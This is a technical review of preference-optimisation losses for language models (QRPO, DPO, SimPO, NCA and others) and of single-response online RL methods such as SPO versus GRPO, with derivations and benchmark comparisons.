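The experiments compared QRPO with three pairwise methods. DPO and SimPO learn only from which response is better. REBEL, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, trains the gap between two implicit rewards to match the gap between the actual rewards. Its squared pairwise loss is the one Richemond and colleagues derived when they looked for a version of DRO without a value network. REBEL originally ran in rounds, with a new reference policy each time, but these experiments used only one round.

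Matrenok and colleagues trained two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and from Magpie-Air, a synthetic dataset whose responses come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either of those in training. The reward model ArmoRM scored responses for QRPO and REBEL and chose the winners for DPO and SimPO. (The exception was UltraFeedback's original pairs, which kept GPT-4's labels.)

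Matrenok and colleagues tried the same number of settings for every method, which is unusual. They report that Meng and colleagues tried four times as many settings for SimPO as for DPO when they introduced SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues tested nine combinations of β and learning rate for each method. They ran each combination with six kinds of training data, which varied in whether the model had extra supervised fine-tuning and whether it wrote the responses itself. Including nine runs on a coding task, they trained 225 models per method, and they used a validation set to choose which one to report. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

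| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in all four columns. On Llama, it led SimPO by 1.4 and 2.8 points. On Mistral, it led by 0.4 points with one dataset and tied with DPO on the other. Without length control, DPO was ahead of QRPO on Mistral with both datasets (49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%). DPO's responses also had slightly higher average ArmoRM scores on Magpie-Air.

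The smaller leads may well be due to chance. The uncorrected win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the reported errors exclude variation between training runs, because repeating each run would have cost too much. QRPO's 10.4-point lead over DPO on Llama with UltraFeedback is harder to attribute to chance, but SimPO closed most of that gap using only paired comparisons.

REBEL's results also complicate the explanation that QRPO does well because it keeps more of the reward. REBEL uses the exact difference between two rewards, which DPO discards, yet it trailed DPO in three of the four columns and was 0.1 points ahead in the other. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference response, so its labels were all 0 or 1, and a finer reward signal cannot explain why it did well there.

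Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of the comparison because it trains two networks and has no open implementation, and KTO because Meng and colleagues had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. The results therefore don't show which single-response method is best. They also don't establish that pointwise losses beat pairwise ones in general, since pairwise losses did better in the controlled comparison described in the next section.

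### Partial credit on programming problems

Programming is a natural test for QRPO because the reward is already a number. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 2,600 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The reward was the share of test cases a solution passed, and the median problem had about 100 tests. After supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model wrote 20 solutions per problem, which the researchers grouped into ten random pairs for the pairwise methods.

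| Average share of tests passed | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 30.1% | 26.1% |
| DPO | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 31.6% | 32.7% |

QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on the test problems disappears on the validation problems. Each set contains only about 110 problems, and REBEL and SimPO scored 4 to 6 points lower on one set than on the other, so the choice of problems affects scores more than the choice between QRPO and DPO does. QRPO seems to have matched DPO and probably beat REBEL and SimPO.

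Ties may have hurt QRPO's performance. If all 20 solutions to a problem fail every test, each scores as high as all the others, so each gets a quantile of 1 and training makes all of them more probable. Two easy fixes to test would be counting each tie as half and dropping prompts on which every response scores the same.

### When more reference responses help

Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference responses for Llama on Magpie-Air and measured the trained model's average ArmoRM score. Scores rose steadily with the number of references when the reference policy had written the training responses. When the stronger model had written them, one or three references did almost as well as many.

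The difference comes from where the training responses rank among the reference policy's own. A response from the reference policy can rank anywhere, and it takes many reference responses to tell the 60th percentile from the 90th. A stronger model's responses usually score higher than everything the reference policy writes, so their estimated quantile is near 1 whether they are compared with one reference response or twenty. For the same reason, quantiles become less informative as the policy in training improves on the reference policy, so Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy from time to time.

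The best choice of data depended on β. At β = 0.1, the model's own responses gave better results than the stronger model's, even with few references. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best scores of the experiment, and the model's own responses needed many references to come close.

### Length bias

ArmoRM was trained to counteract the usual preference for longer responses, and Matrenok and colleagues examined whether policies trained on its scores retain this correction. For each response by a trained model, they compared its length with that of the reference responses to the same prompt and calculated its implicit reward. If implicit reward rises with relative length, the policy has learned to favor longer responses.

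In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, implicit reward rose with response length for DPO and SimPO but showed no such trend for QRPO and REBEL. SimPO produced shorter responses than DPO overall, but its implicit reward favored the longer ones just as strongly. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's scores include a correction for length, and that reducing the scores to a winner and a loser removes this correction.

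This explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO. REBEL trained on differences between the actual scores, whereas this QRPO model had one reference response per prompt, so it too trained on wins and losses. REBEL is a pairwise method, so its result cannot be due to learning from single responses.

The QRPO models still wrote long answers. On Magpie-Air, AlpacaEval 2's length correction lowered the win rates of QRPO and DPO by almost the same amount, from 56.5% to 50.6% for QRPO and from 53.7% to 47.7% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the Llama QRPO model's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8% but raised DPO's from 34.3% to 39.4%. The 16-point drop suggests that this QRPO model wrote much longer answers than the benchmark's baseline. A user would notice only the length, but the two findings are compatible, because a policy can write at length in general without favouring its longest responses to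 each prompt.

### When the probability of both responses falls

The main theoretical argument for absolute targets is that DPO tends to make both responses in a pair less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues show how much harm this can do. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses the models had generated themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and DPO moved probability away from the preferred refusal as well as the rejected one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A smaller experiment shows the mechanism by using "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, which sharply raised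 the probability of "Yes".

Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO avoids this because each response has its own target, which no other response can change. If a response's quantile is above the baseline, training raises its probability. This worked as intended at β = 0.1 in a preference dataset where preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. The preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

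At lower values of β, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the probabilities of both groups fell. The formula predicts this, because the average quantile of 0.91 is below the baseline, which is 0.954 at β = 0.01. All the QRPO models in the AlpacaEval 2 comparison used a β of 0.003 or less, so QRPO's best chat results come from the range in which both probabilities fall, which QRPO is supposed to prevent. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that training at such low values relies on the model to generalise in the right direction. They often saw rapid improvement followed by a sharp decline.

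A very small β could teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Suppose the model writes two refusals to such a request, with quantiles of 0.9 and 0.6. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratios are +1.3 and −1.7, so training favours the better refusal. At β = 0.001, they are about −93 and −393, so training should make both refusals extremely unlikely and favour responses in the top 0.7%. If the scorer is sound, those are excellent refusals, but the dataset may contain none of them, and the model could just as well learn to comply. QRPO would then have the same problem as DPO, because its targets, though finite, would be too low to prevent it.

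A fall in probability is not always a fault, though. The log-ratio averaged over the reference policy's responses equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which can't be positive, so any method that changes the policy lowers the average log-probability of these responses. For QRPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1, the average log-ratio is −2.7. It matters which responses gain the lost probability, but a dataset of responses that should all become less probable gives little information about that, whether the loss is pointwise or pairwise.

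For large training runs, Matrenok and colleagues recommend a safer approach, with β around 0.1 and several rounds of training. After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference and generates new responses. They show that N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N, so two rounds at 0.1 would be equivalent to one at 0.05. However, the proof assumes a fixed reward, and QRPO's quantiles change whenever the reference policy does. In best-of-N terms, one round at β = 0.05 is like choosing the best of 21 samples. Two rounds at 0.1 with new quantiles are like choosing the best of 11 responses that were each already the best of 11, which is equivalent to choosing the best of 121. Repeated rounds with QRPO therefore move the policy much further than one round at β/N would.

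### Use in the Apertus models

QRPO has already been used to train released models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes two open multilingual models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. The team used QRPO for the final alignment stage, which covered helpfulness, honesty, safety and when to refuse. The larger model's card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, also lists QRPO.

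The team sampled ten reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles, and also trained on them along with responses from other models. A reward model scored some of the data. A language model judged the rest, either scoring each response or ranking responses against one another. Rankings are enough because QRPO uses only the order of the responses to each prompt.

Apertus shows that the method works at 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of the largest model in the original experiments. Apertus is weaker evidence that QRPO beats the alternatives. The main benchmark results are for the finished models, after both supervised fine-tuning and alignment, so they do not isolate QRPO's contribution. All three of QRPO's inventors also worked on Apertus, and no independent group appears to have repeated their comparison with DPO. The model card for the 2026 successor, Swiss AI's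 *Apertus v1.5 8B*, mentions an improved post-training recipe but does not name the alignment method.

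## A controlled comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses

QRPO differs from DPO in its rewards and baseline as well as its loss, so its win over DPO may not come from the pointwise loss. To isolate the effect of the loss, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained models on the same preference pairs with four pairwise and four pointwise losses. The pairwise losses did better on chat with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, though not on every task. In a 2025 workshop version of the paper, they had already identified pairing as the key factor.

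### Eight losses on the same pairs

The pairwise losses are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The pointwise losses are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. ORPO and ASFT show the difference most clearly because they score a response in the same way. If p is the response's average probability per token (a geometric mean), its score is the log-odds o = log( p / (1 − p) ). For a preferred response with score o_w and a rejected one with score o_l, the losses are

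−log σ( β · o_w − β · o_l )  for ORPO

−log σ( β · o_w ) − log σ( −β · o_l )  for ASFT

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves ORPO's loss unchanged but changes ASFT's. ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's, and the same algebra shows that BCO's classifier loss is an upper bound on DPO's. If ASFT used the log-ratio instead of the log-odds, it would be the same as BCO without the reward shift.

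DPO and SimPO use the same curve as ORPO with different scores. IPO trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value, 1/(2β). The other three pointwise losses also use log-ratios. With ρ for the log-ratio and s = β · ρ for the implicit reward, they are

−σ(s_w) + σ(s_l)  for APO-Zero

−log σ(s_w) − ½ · log σ(−s_w) − ½ · log σ(−s_l)  for NCA

−log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + ( ρ_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( ρ_l + 1/(2β) )²  for Cal-DPO

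Two of these are closely related to methods for single responses. APO-Zero is equivalent to splitting each pair into two single responses and applying KTO with equal weights and the reference point z₀ fixed at zero, since the two losses differ only by a constant. Cal-DPO's squared terms equal DRO's loss, up to a constant factor, with rewards of +½ and −½ and a baseline of zero for every prompt. Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, so it is not purely pointwise.

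*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces APO-Zero, a loss designed to control whether a response becomes more or less probable, which DPO leaves open. The right direction depends on the model. Weaker models than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses, so making those responses more probable could harm Llama-3-8B-Instruct. APO-Zero always raises the probability of the preferred response, while a companion loss, APO-down, lowers it for models that already write better than the data. In the paper's own experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an APO loss beat DPO and KTO on all four datasets.

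### Tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts. ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and had no β, so they separated the stages and added β to both methods. On summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0, so a comparison without tuning would have made ASFT look much worse.

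The researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tried, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so a wider search could have widened or narrowed the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. The gap remained when the researchers averaged each loss's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2, so it was not due to one lucky setting. The weakest pairwise loss scored 25.7% and the strongest pointwise loss 22.8%.

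### Summaries and chat

GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The chat benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2 (with length control), Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, where the judge model, Kimi K2.5, scored each answer.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
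| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
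| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

On summaries, every loss except ASFT had a win rate above 90%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest. A win rate near 92% on 500 posts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so only ASFT differs clearly from the rest. On chat with the 3B model, all eight losses scored within 1.1 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2.

On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all three chat benchmarks. The average lead was 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B on those two benchmarks, although some margins were small, such as SimPO's 23.1% against Cal-DPO's 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

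AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a judge that compares answers directly, which may favour models trained on comparisons, as the results of Bansal and colleagues suggested. MT-Bench is a partial check on this possible bias because its judge scores answers instead of comparing them. Models trained with pairwise losses still scored higher on MT-Bench, but IPO's lead over APO-Zero was only 0.06 on a ten-point scale.

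### One grouping in seventy

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such a clean split could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. If pairing made no difference, the true grouping would be no more likely than any other to have the largest gap between group averages. The p-value is the share of groupings with a gap at least as large as the true one. When the four pairwise losses take the top four places, no other grouping has as large a gap, so p is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can give.

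| Measure | 3B: average pairwise lead | 3B: p | 8B: average pairwise lead | 8B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The 3B value of 0.057 is 4/70. SimPO scored slightly below ASFT and Cal-DPO, so three other groupings had a larger gap.

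A perfect split gives the same p-value whether the gap is large or small. The 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard with the 3B model therefore looks as significant as the 4.85-point lead with the 8B model, even though many of the 3B confidence intervals overlap. The four measures also score the same trained models, so they are not independent confirmations. The losses are not independent examples of their type either, since DPO, SimPO and ORPO share one curve. The comparison between ORPO and ASFT is easier to interpret, because they differ only in whether the loss subtracts one score from the other. ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model.

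### Mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used about 53,000 pairs of solutions from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks with checkable answers. At 7 billion parameters, the two groups overlapped, with accuracies of 28.9% to 30.2% for pairwise losses and 28.4% to 29.4% for pointwise losses. At 14 billion, every pairwise loss gave higher accuracy (31.5% to 32.8%) than every pointwise loss (30.8% to 31.0%).

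The researchers also put each of two other scoring formulas, from AlphaPO and f-DPO, into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. Together with ORPO and ASFT, this gives three matched comparisons at each size.

| Score | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
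| f-DPO, forward-KL version | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the smaller model and 0.9 to 2.4 on the larger. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that pairing itself helps, since each comparison uses the same data, model and score for both versions and involves no judge.

The advantage did not extend to every benchmark. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six, Cal-DPO had the best score for a 14B model at 87.6%, followed by DPO at 87.3%. On the very hard AIME 2024 problems, all eight losses scored between 1.6% and 2.5%. The clearest gap was on MATH500, which is of medium difficulty, where the pairwise losses scored 54% to 55% and the pointwise losses 50% to 51%.

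### The capacity explanation

A pointwise loss trains a model to change a prompt's average score over its responses, but a pairwise loss does not. That average may be high or low for reasons unrelated to which response is better, and Gorbatovski and colleagues think that changing it uses up some of the model's capacity.

The gradients show why. Suppose β = 1, the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected response scores 1, so the model already ranks them correctly.

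| | Push up on preferred response | Push down on rejected response | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0 |
| ASFT | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.612 down |

Like DPO, any pairwise loss pushes the two responses' scores in opposite directions with equal strength. ASFT's pushes are equal only when one score is as far above zero as the other is below it. Here, training still raises the preferred response's score, but it lowers the rejected one's much more, so their average falls even if the gap between them is already wide enough. BCO's reward shift reduces the same imbalance, so the capacity explanation partly restates the baseline problem.

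If this explanation is right, the gap between the two kinds of loss should be largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity both to adjust the averages and to learn the ranking. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to adjust the averages much, so both kinds of loss do equally badly. On tasks in between, adjusting the averages takes up some of the capacity the model would otherwise use to learn the ranking.

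A toy experiment reproduced this pattern. Each of its 2,000 examples consisted of three random numbers, one representing the prompt and two representing the quality of the responses. The researchers added 0.9 to both quality values whenever the prompt was below 0.5, then trained tiny networks to score the responses. Without this shift, all losses were equally accurate at every network size. With the shift, the results overlapped for networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and their advantage disappeared above four. The pointwise networks also removed more of the shift from their scores.

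However, the toy task makes the explanation easy to confirm, because ranking requires only the response's own number, while removing the shift requires the network to learn where the shift begins. The evidence from real models is mixed. In the 8B models, a larger share of the variation in scores was between prompts after pairwise training, as predicted, but the 3B models showed no clear pattern. The researchers also did not measure difficulty separately from the results. They class summaries as easy for a 3B model and chat as hard, which fits the explanation but does not test it. MATH500 is somewhat better evidence, because the scores on the three mathematics benchmarks show their order of difficulty.

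The tuned settings suggest another possible cause. On the 8B model, the best β was 0.0003 for NCA and 0.003 for DPO. If training has left the preferred response's log-ratio at 0 and lowered the rejected one's to −1,000, DPO's push on the pair has fallen to about a tenth of its starting strength. NCA's push on the preferred response is unchanged, and its push on the rejected one is still at 85%. At such a small β, NCA's two pushes are also nearly equal, so they put little net pressure on the average log-ratio. The wasted effort may come mostly from further separating pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which Gorbatovski and colleagues mention as part of their account.

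### NCA with actual scores

The version of NCA in this test learned only which response won. The original method uses scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from a classification problem: given a response that is equally likely to come from the reference policy or the optimal policy, which one wrote it? The probability that it was the optimal policy is σ( log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ), so training a classifier on this problem also trains the policy. For a prompt with k scored responses, the loss is

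−Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/k) · log σ(−s_i) ],  where w_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

The parameter α controls how strongly the rewards change the policy. The first term raises a response's implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at

s_i = r_i/α − log( average of exp(r_j/α) )

NCA therefore estimates the baseline with a plain average over the logged responses. With α = 1 and rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the baseline is 1.05 and the targets are +0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. This average fails with one response per prompt, as it would in RPO, so NCA cannot learn from single-trajectory data. With two responses and α close to zero, the formula reduces to the version Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, in which the preferred response's target is log 2 even if both responses are poor.

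Chen and colleagues also derived a relative version, InfoNCA, which compares all k responses at once and becomes DPO when k is 2 and α approaches zero. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with each method. The last column shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of ordinary DPO. The AlpacaEval scores come from the benchmark's first version.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to DPO |
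|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response and one other | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four scored responses | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA, four scored responses | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Once both methods could use the scores, the absolute loss (NCA) and the relative loss (InfoNCA) did about equally well. InfoNCA scored higher on the two automatic benchmarks, while human judges favored NCA. The second row suggests that part of their advantage over ordinary DPO came from using more responses per prompt.

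Chen and colleagues found that NCA did much better than DPO when trained on UltraInteract's pairs. Across eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 35.7 with NCA and 25.5 with DPO. A larger Mixtral model averaged 57.9 with NCA and 50.1 with DPO, compared with 56.3 before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the mathematics part of the same dataset and found the opposite, with DPO 2.0 points ahead of NCA on the 14B model. The two studies used different models, but tuning probably matters too. Chen and colleagues saw DPO collapse at some settings where NCA did not. A developer who can do only one or two training runs may therefore have reason to prefer NCA, even if a well-tuned DPO is better.

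### Other comparisons on shared data

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) compares several losses for training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, trying a range of β for each. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, ahead of KTO at 17.4% and NCA at 17.2%. The order reversed on MT-Bench, where NCA scored 6.03, KTO 5.98 and DPO 5.52. KTO and NCA also clearly beat DPO with the older Pythia-6.9B trained on the Anthropic-HH dataset.

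Their theory helps to locate what pairing contributes. If d is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss on a pair is

−log σ(d) = −d/2 − ½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

Only the first term depends on which response won, and it splits into one part for each response, so DPO's learning signal is already pointwise. The bracketed term is the same whichever response won, and it keeps the gap from growing too large. Only this restraint needs a pair, and NCA loses it at a very small β.

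DPO's restraint covers only the two logged responses, so their probabilities can still fall together. Guo and colleagues extend it to all other responses by treating them as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the logged responses. With this addition, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels gave a win rate of 20.5%, and training on pairs gave 20.2%. A pointwise loss with a suitable restraint can apparently perform as well as a pairwise one, although the researchers were testing their own method and the result comes from one model.

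Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems. At 7 billion parameters, all three pairwise losses beat KTO: SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4% and KTO 80.2%. At 1.5 billion, KTO (51.2%) beat DPO (49.1%) and SimPO (38.7%). Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at the smaller size, including KTO, Cal-DPO and APO, and none was significantly better. But Li used the same learning rate and β = 0.1 for every loss. In the mathematics experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β was 20 for SimPO and at most 0.0003 for Cal-DPO, so Li's ranking partly reflects which losses suit the shared settings.

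The same question arises for reward models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of loss on identical labels for individual reasoning steps, and finds that models trained with the pairwise loss mark fewer wrong steps as right. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse when such an advantage should appear, and prove results close to the capacity explanation. They assume that a reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt. If the model cannot represent the second part, fitting absolute rewards distorts its estimate of the first. Fitting differences between rewards for the same prompt avoids this because the second part cancels.

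Lee and colleagues also show that pairwise regression can be the worse choice. In one simulation, each prompt had eight responses, and a response departed from the prompt's usual quality only 2% of the time, so about 85% of prompts would offer no informative comparison. Pointwise regression did better when there was no prompt-only shift, because it could learn from differences between prompts. Pairwise regression overtook it as the shift grew.

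They then trained simple scorers on a language model's internal representations, using rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise version picked better responses than the pointwise version for all three reward models. At 512 responses, the gap between its picks and the best available response was 10% to 24% smaller. Few preference datasets have close to that many responses per prompt.

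### Why QRPO could still beat DPO

The eight-loss test covered offline training on complete pairs with binary labels. It did not include unpaired responses, graded rewards, KTO, DRO or QRPO. Its design also favours pairwise losses, because a label from a pair is relative and a pointwise loss treats it as absolute. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and is trained on a pair worth 8 and 6. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT all start by making the answer worth 8 more probable.

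QRPO would rank both answers against the model's own and, because both rank low, set both targets below zero. It uses a real score and a matching baseline, and none of the four pointwise losses in the test has both. This difference would reconcile the results with those of Matrenok and colleagues, whose pointwise method beat DPO on the same dataset. The explanation remains an inference, since SimPO came close to QRPO without using scores. UltraFeedback includes the original ratings, so it would be straightforward to test the explanation directly by adding QRPO and DRO to the eight losses, training them on graded scores and giving them the same tuning budget.

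## One response per prompt in online reinforcement learning

All eight losses in that test used a fixed dataset. In online training, a program or reward model scores each new response, so scalar rewards are already standard. For example, a mathematics checker returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without comparing two answers. Most online methods still sample several responses to each prompt because they use the other responses as a baseline for each one.

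The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. For each sampled response, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

( r(x,y) − b(x) ) · ∇log π(y|x)

The difference r − b is the advantage. The update makes the response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the response was sampled from the current policy, the choice of b(x) affects only the noise in the updates. The best baseline is usually close to the policy's average reward on the prompt, which is its success rate when rewards are 0 and 1. A success rate is much easier to estimate than V(x) because it involves no exponential.

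### How GRPO gets its baseline

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage of response i = ( r_i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a mathematics question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the two correct attempts and suppresses the two wrong ones. Each attempt has its own scalar reward, but its advantage depends on the other three. GRPO therefore compares responses within a group and does not learn from single responses.

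If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When a model solves a problem 80% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be correct 17% of the time, and at a success rate of 95% this rises to 66%. *Li²SAO* (2026) also points out that a group can't be used until its slowest response is finished, which causes long delays when a response involves many calls to outside tools.

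### A running success rate for each prompt

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the group with a memory of how the model has done on each prompt. Their method, SPO, samples one response per prompt at each training step. For every prompt, it stores a count of successes s and a count of failures f, and updates them after each new reward r:

s ← γ · s + r,  f ← γ · f + (1 − r),  v̂ = s / (s + f)

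SPO uses the estimated success rate v̂ from before the update as the baseline, because a baseline that already included the new reward would bias the training. The factor γ shrinks the old counts so that the estimate can follow the model as it changes. γ ranges from 0.875 to 0.96, which gives the estimate a memory of roughly 8 to 25 responses. It is lower when the model has changed more since it last answered the prompt.

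Suppose the counts for one prompt are 6.4 successes and 1.6 failures, so v̂ is 0.8. A correct answer, which the model usually writes, has an advantage of only +0.2, while a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.8. With γ at 0.875, a correct answer would raise v̂ to 0.825 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.7. The table compares these advantages with those from a GRPO group on the same prompt, before either method rescales them.

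| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, estimate of 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GRPO, 6 of 8 correct | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO, 7 of 8 correct | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| GRPO, 8 of 8 correct | 0 | |

SPO still learns from a correct answer in the situation where GRPO learns nothing. This benefit shrinks as the model masters a prompt, because the estimated success rate, v̂, approaches 1 and another correct answer provides almost no learning signal. SPO therefore samples prompts with a weight of √( v̂ · (1 − v̂) ) + 0.05, which picks a prompt with an 80% success rate nine times as often as one the model always solves.

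SPO normalises each response's advantage by subtracting the mean of the whole batch and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Because it estimates this scale from about two thousand responses, rather than the eight in a GRPO group, one unusual group can't inflate an update. Every token in a response gets the same normalised advantage, and the update uses PPO's loss, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

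Before training with SPO, however, Xu and Ding sampled eight responses to every prompt to initialise the counts. For 10,000 prompts, that would be 80,000 extra responses, or about 39 training batches, although a developer can reuse the estimates in later experiments with the same model. SPO also needs each prompt to recur during training, so it suits a fixed set of mathematics problems much better than a chatbot's logs, where most prompts appear once.

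### Results against GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and let it run Python code. GRPO batches had 256 prompts with eight responses each, and SPO batches had 2,048 prompts with one response each. They then sampled 32 answers to every problem in five competition benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer and the accuracy of the most common answer among the 32.

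| | Single answer | Most common of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| GRPO | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| SPO | 56.0 | 63.8 |

Xu and Ding emphasise SPO's 3.4-point lead over GRPO in the last column, where SPO was ahead on all five benchmarks. On single answers, SPO's lead was only 0.3 points, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five. SPO probably made the model's correct answers more consistent. Part of the gain may come from how SPO chose prompts, since GRPO sampled them uniformly.

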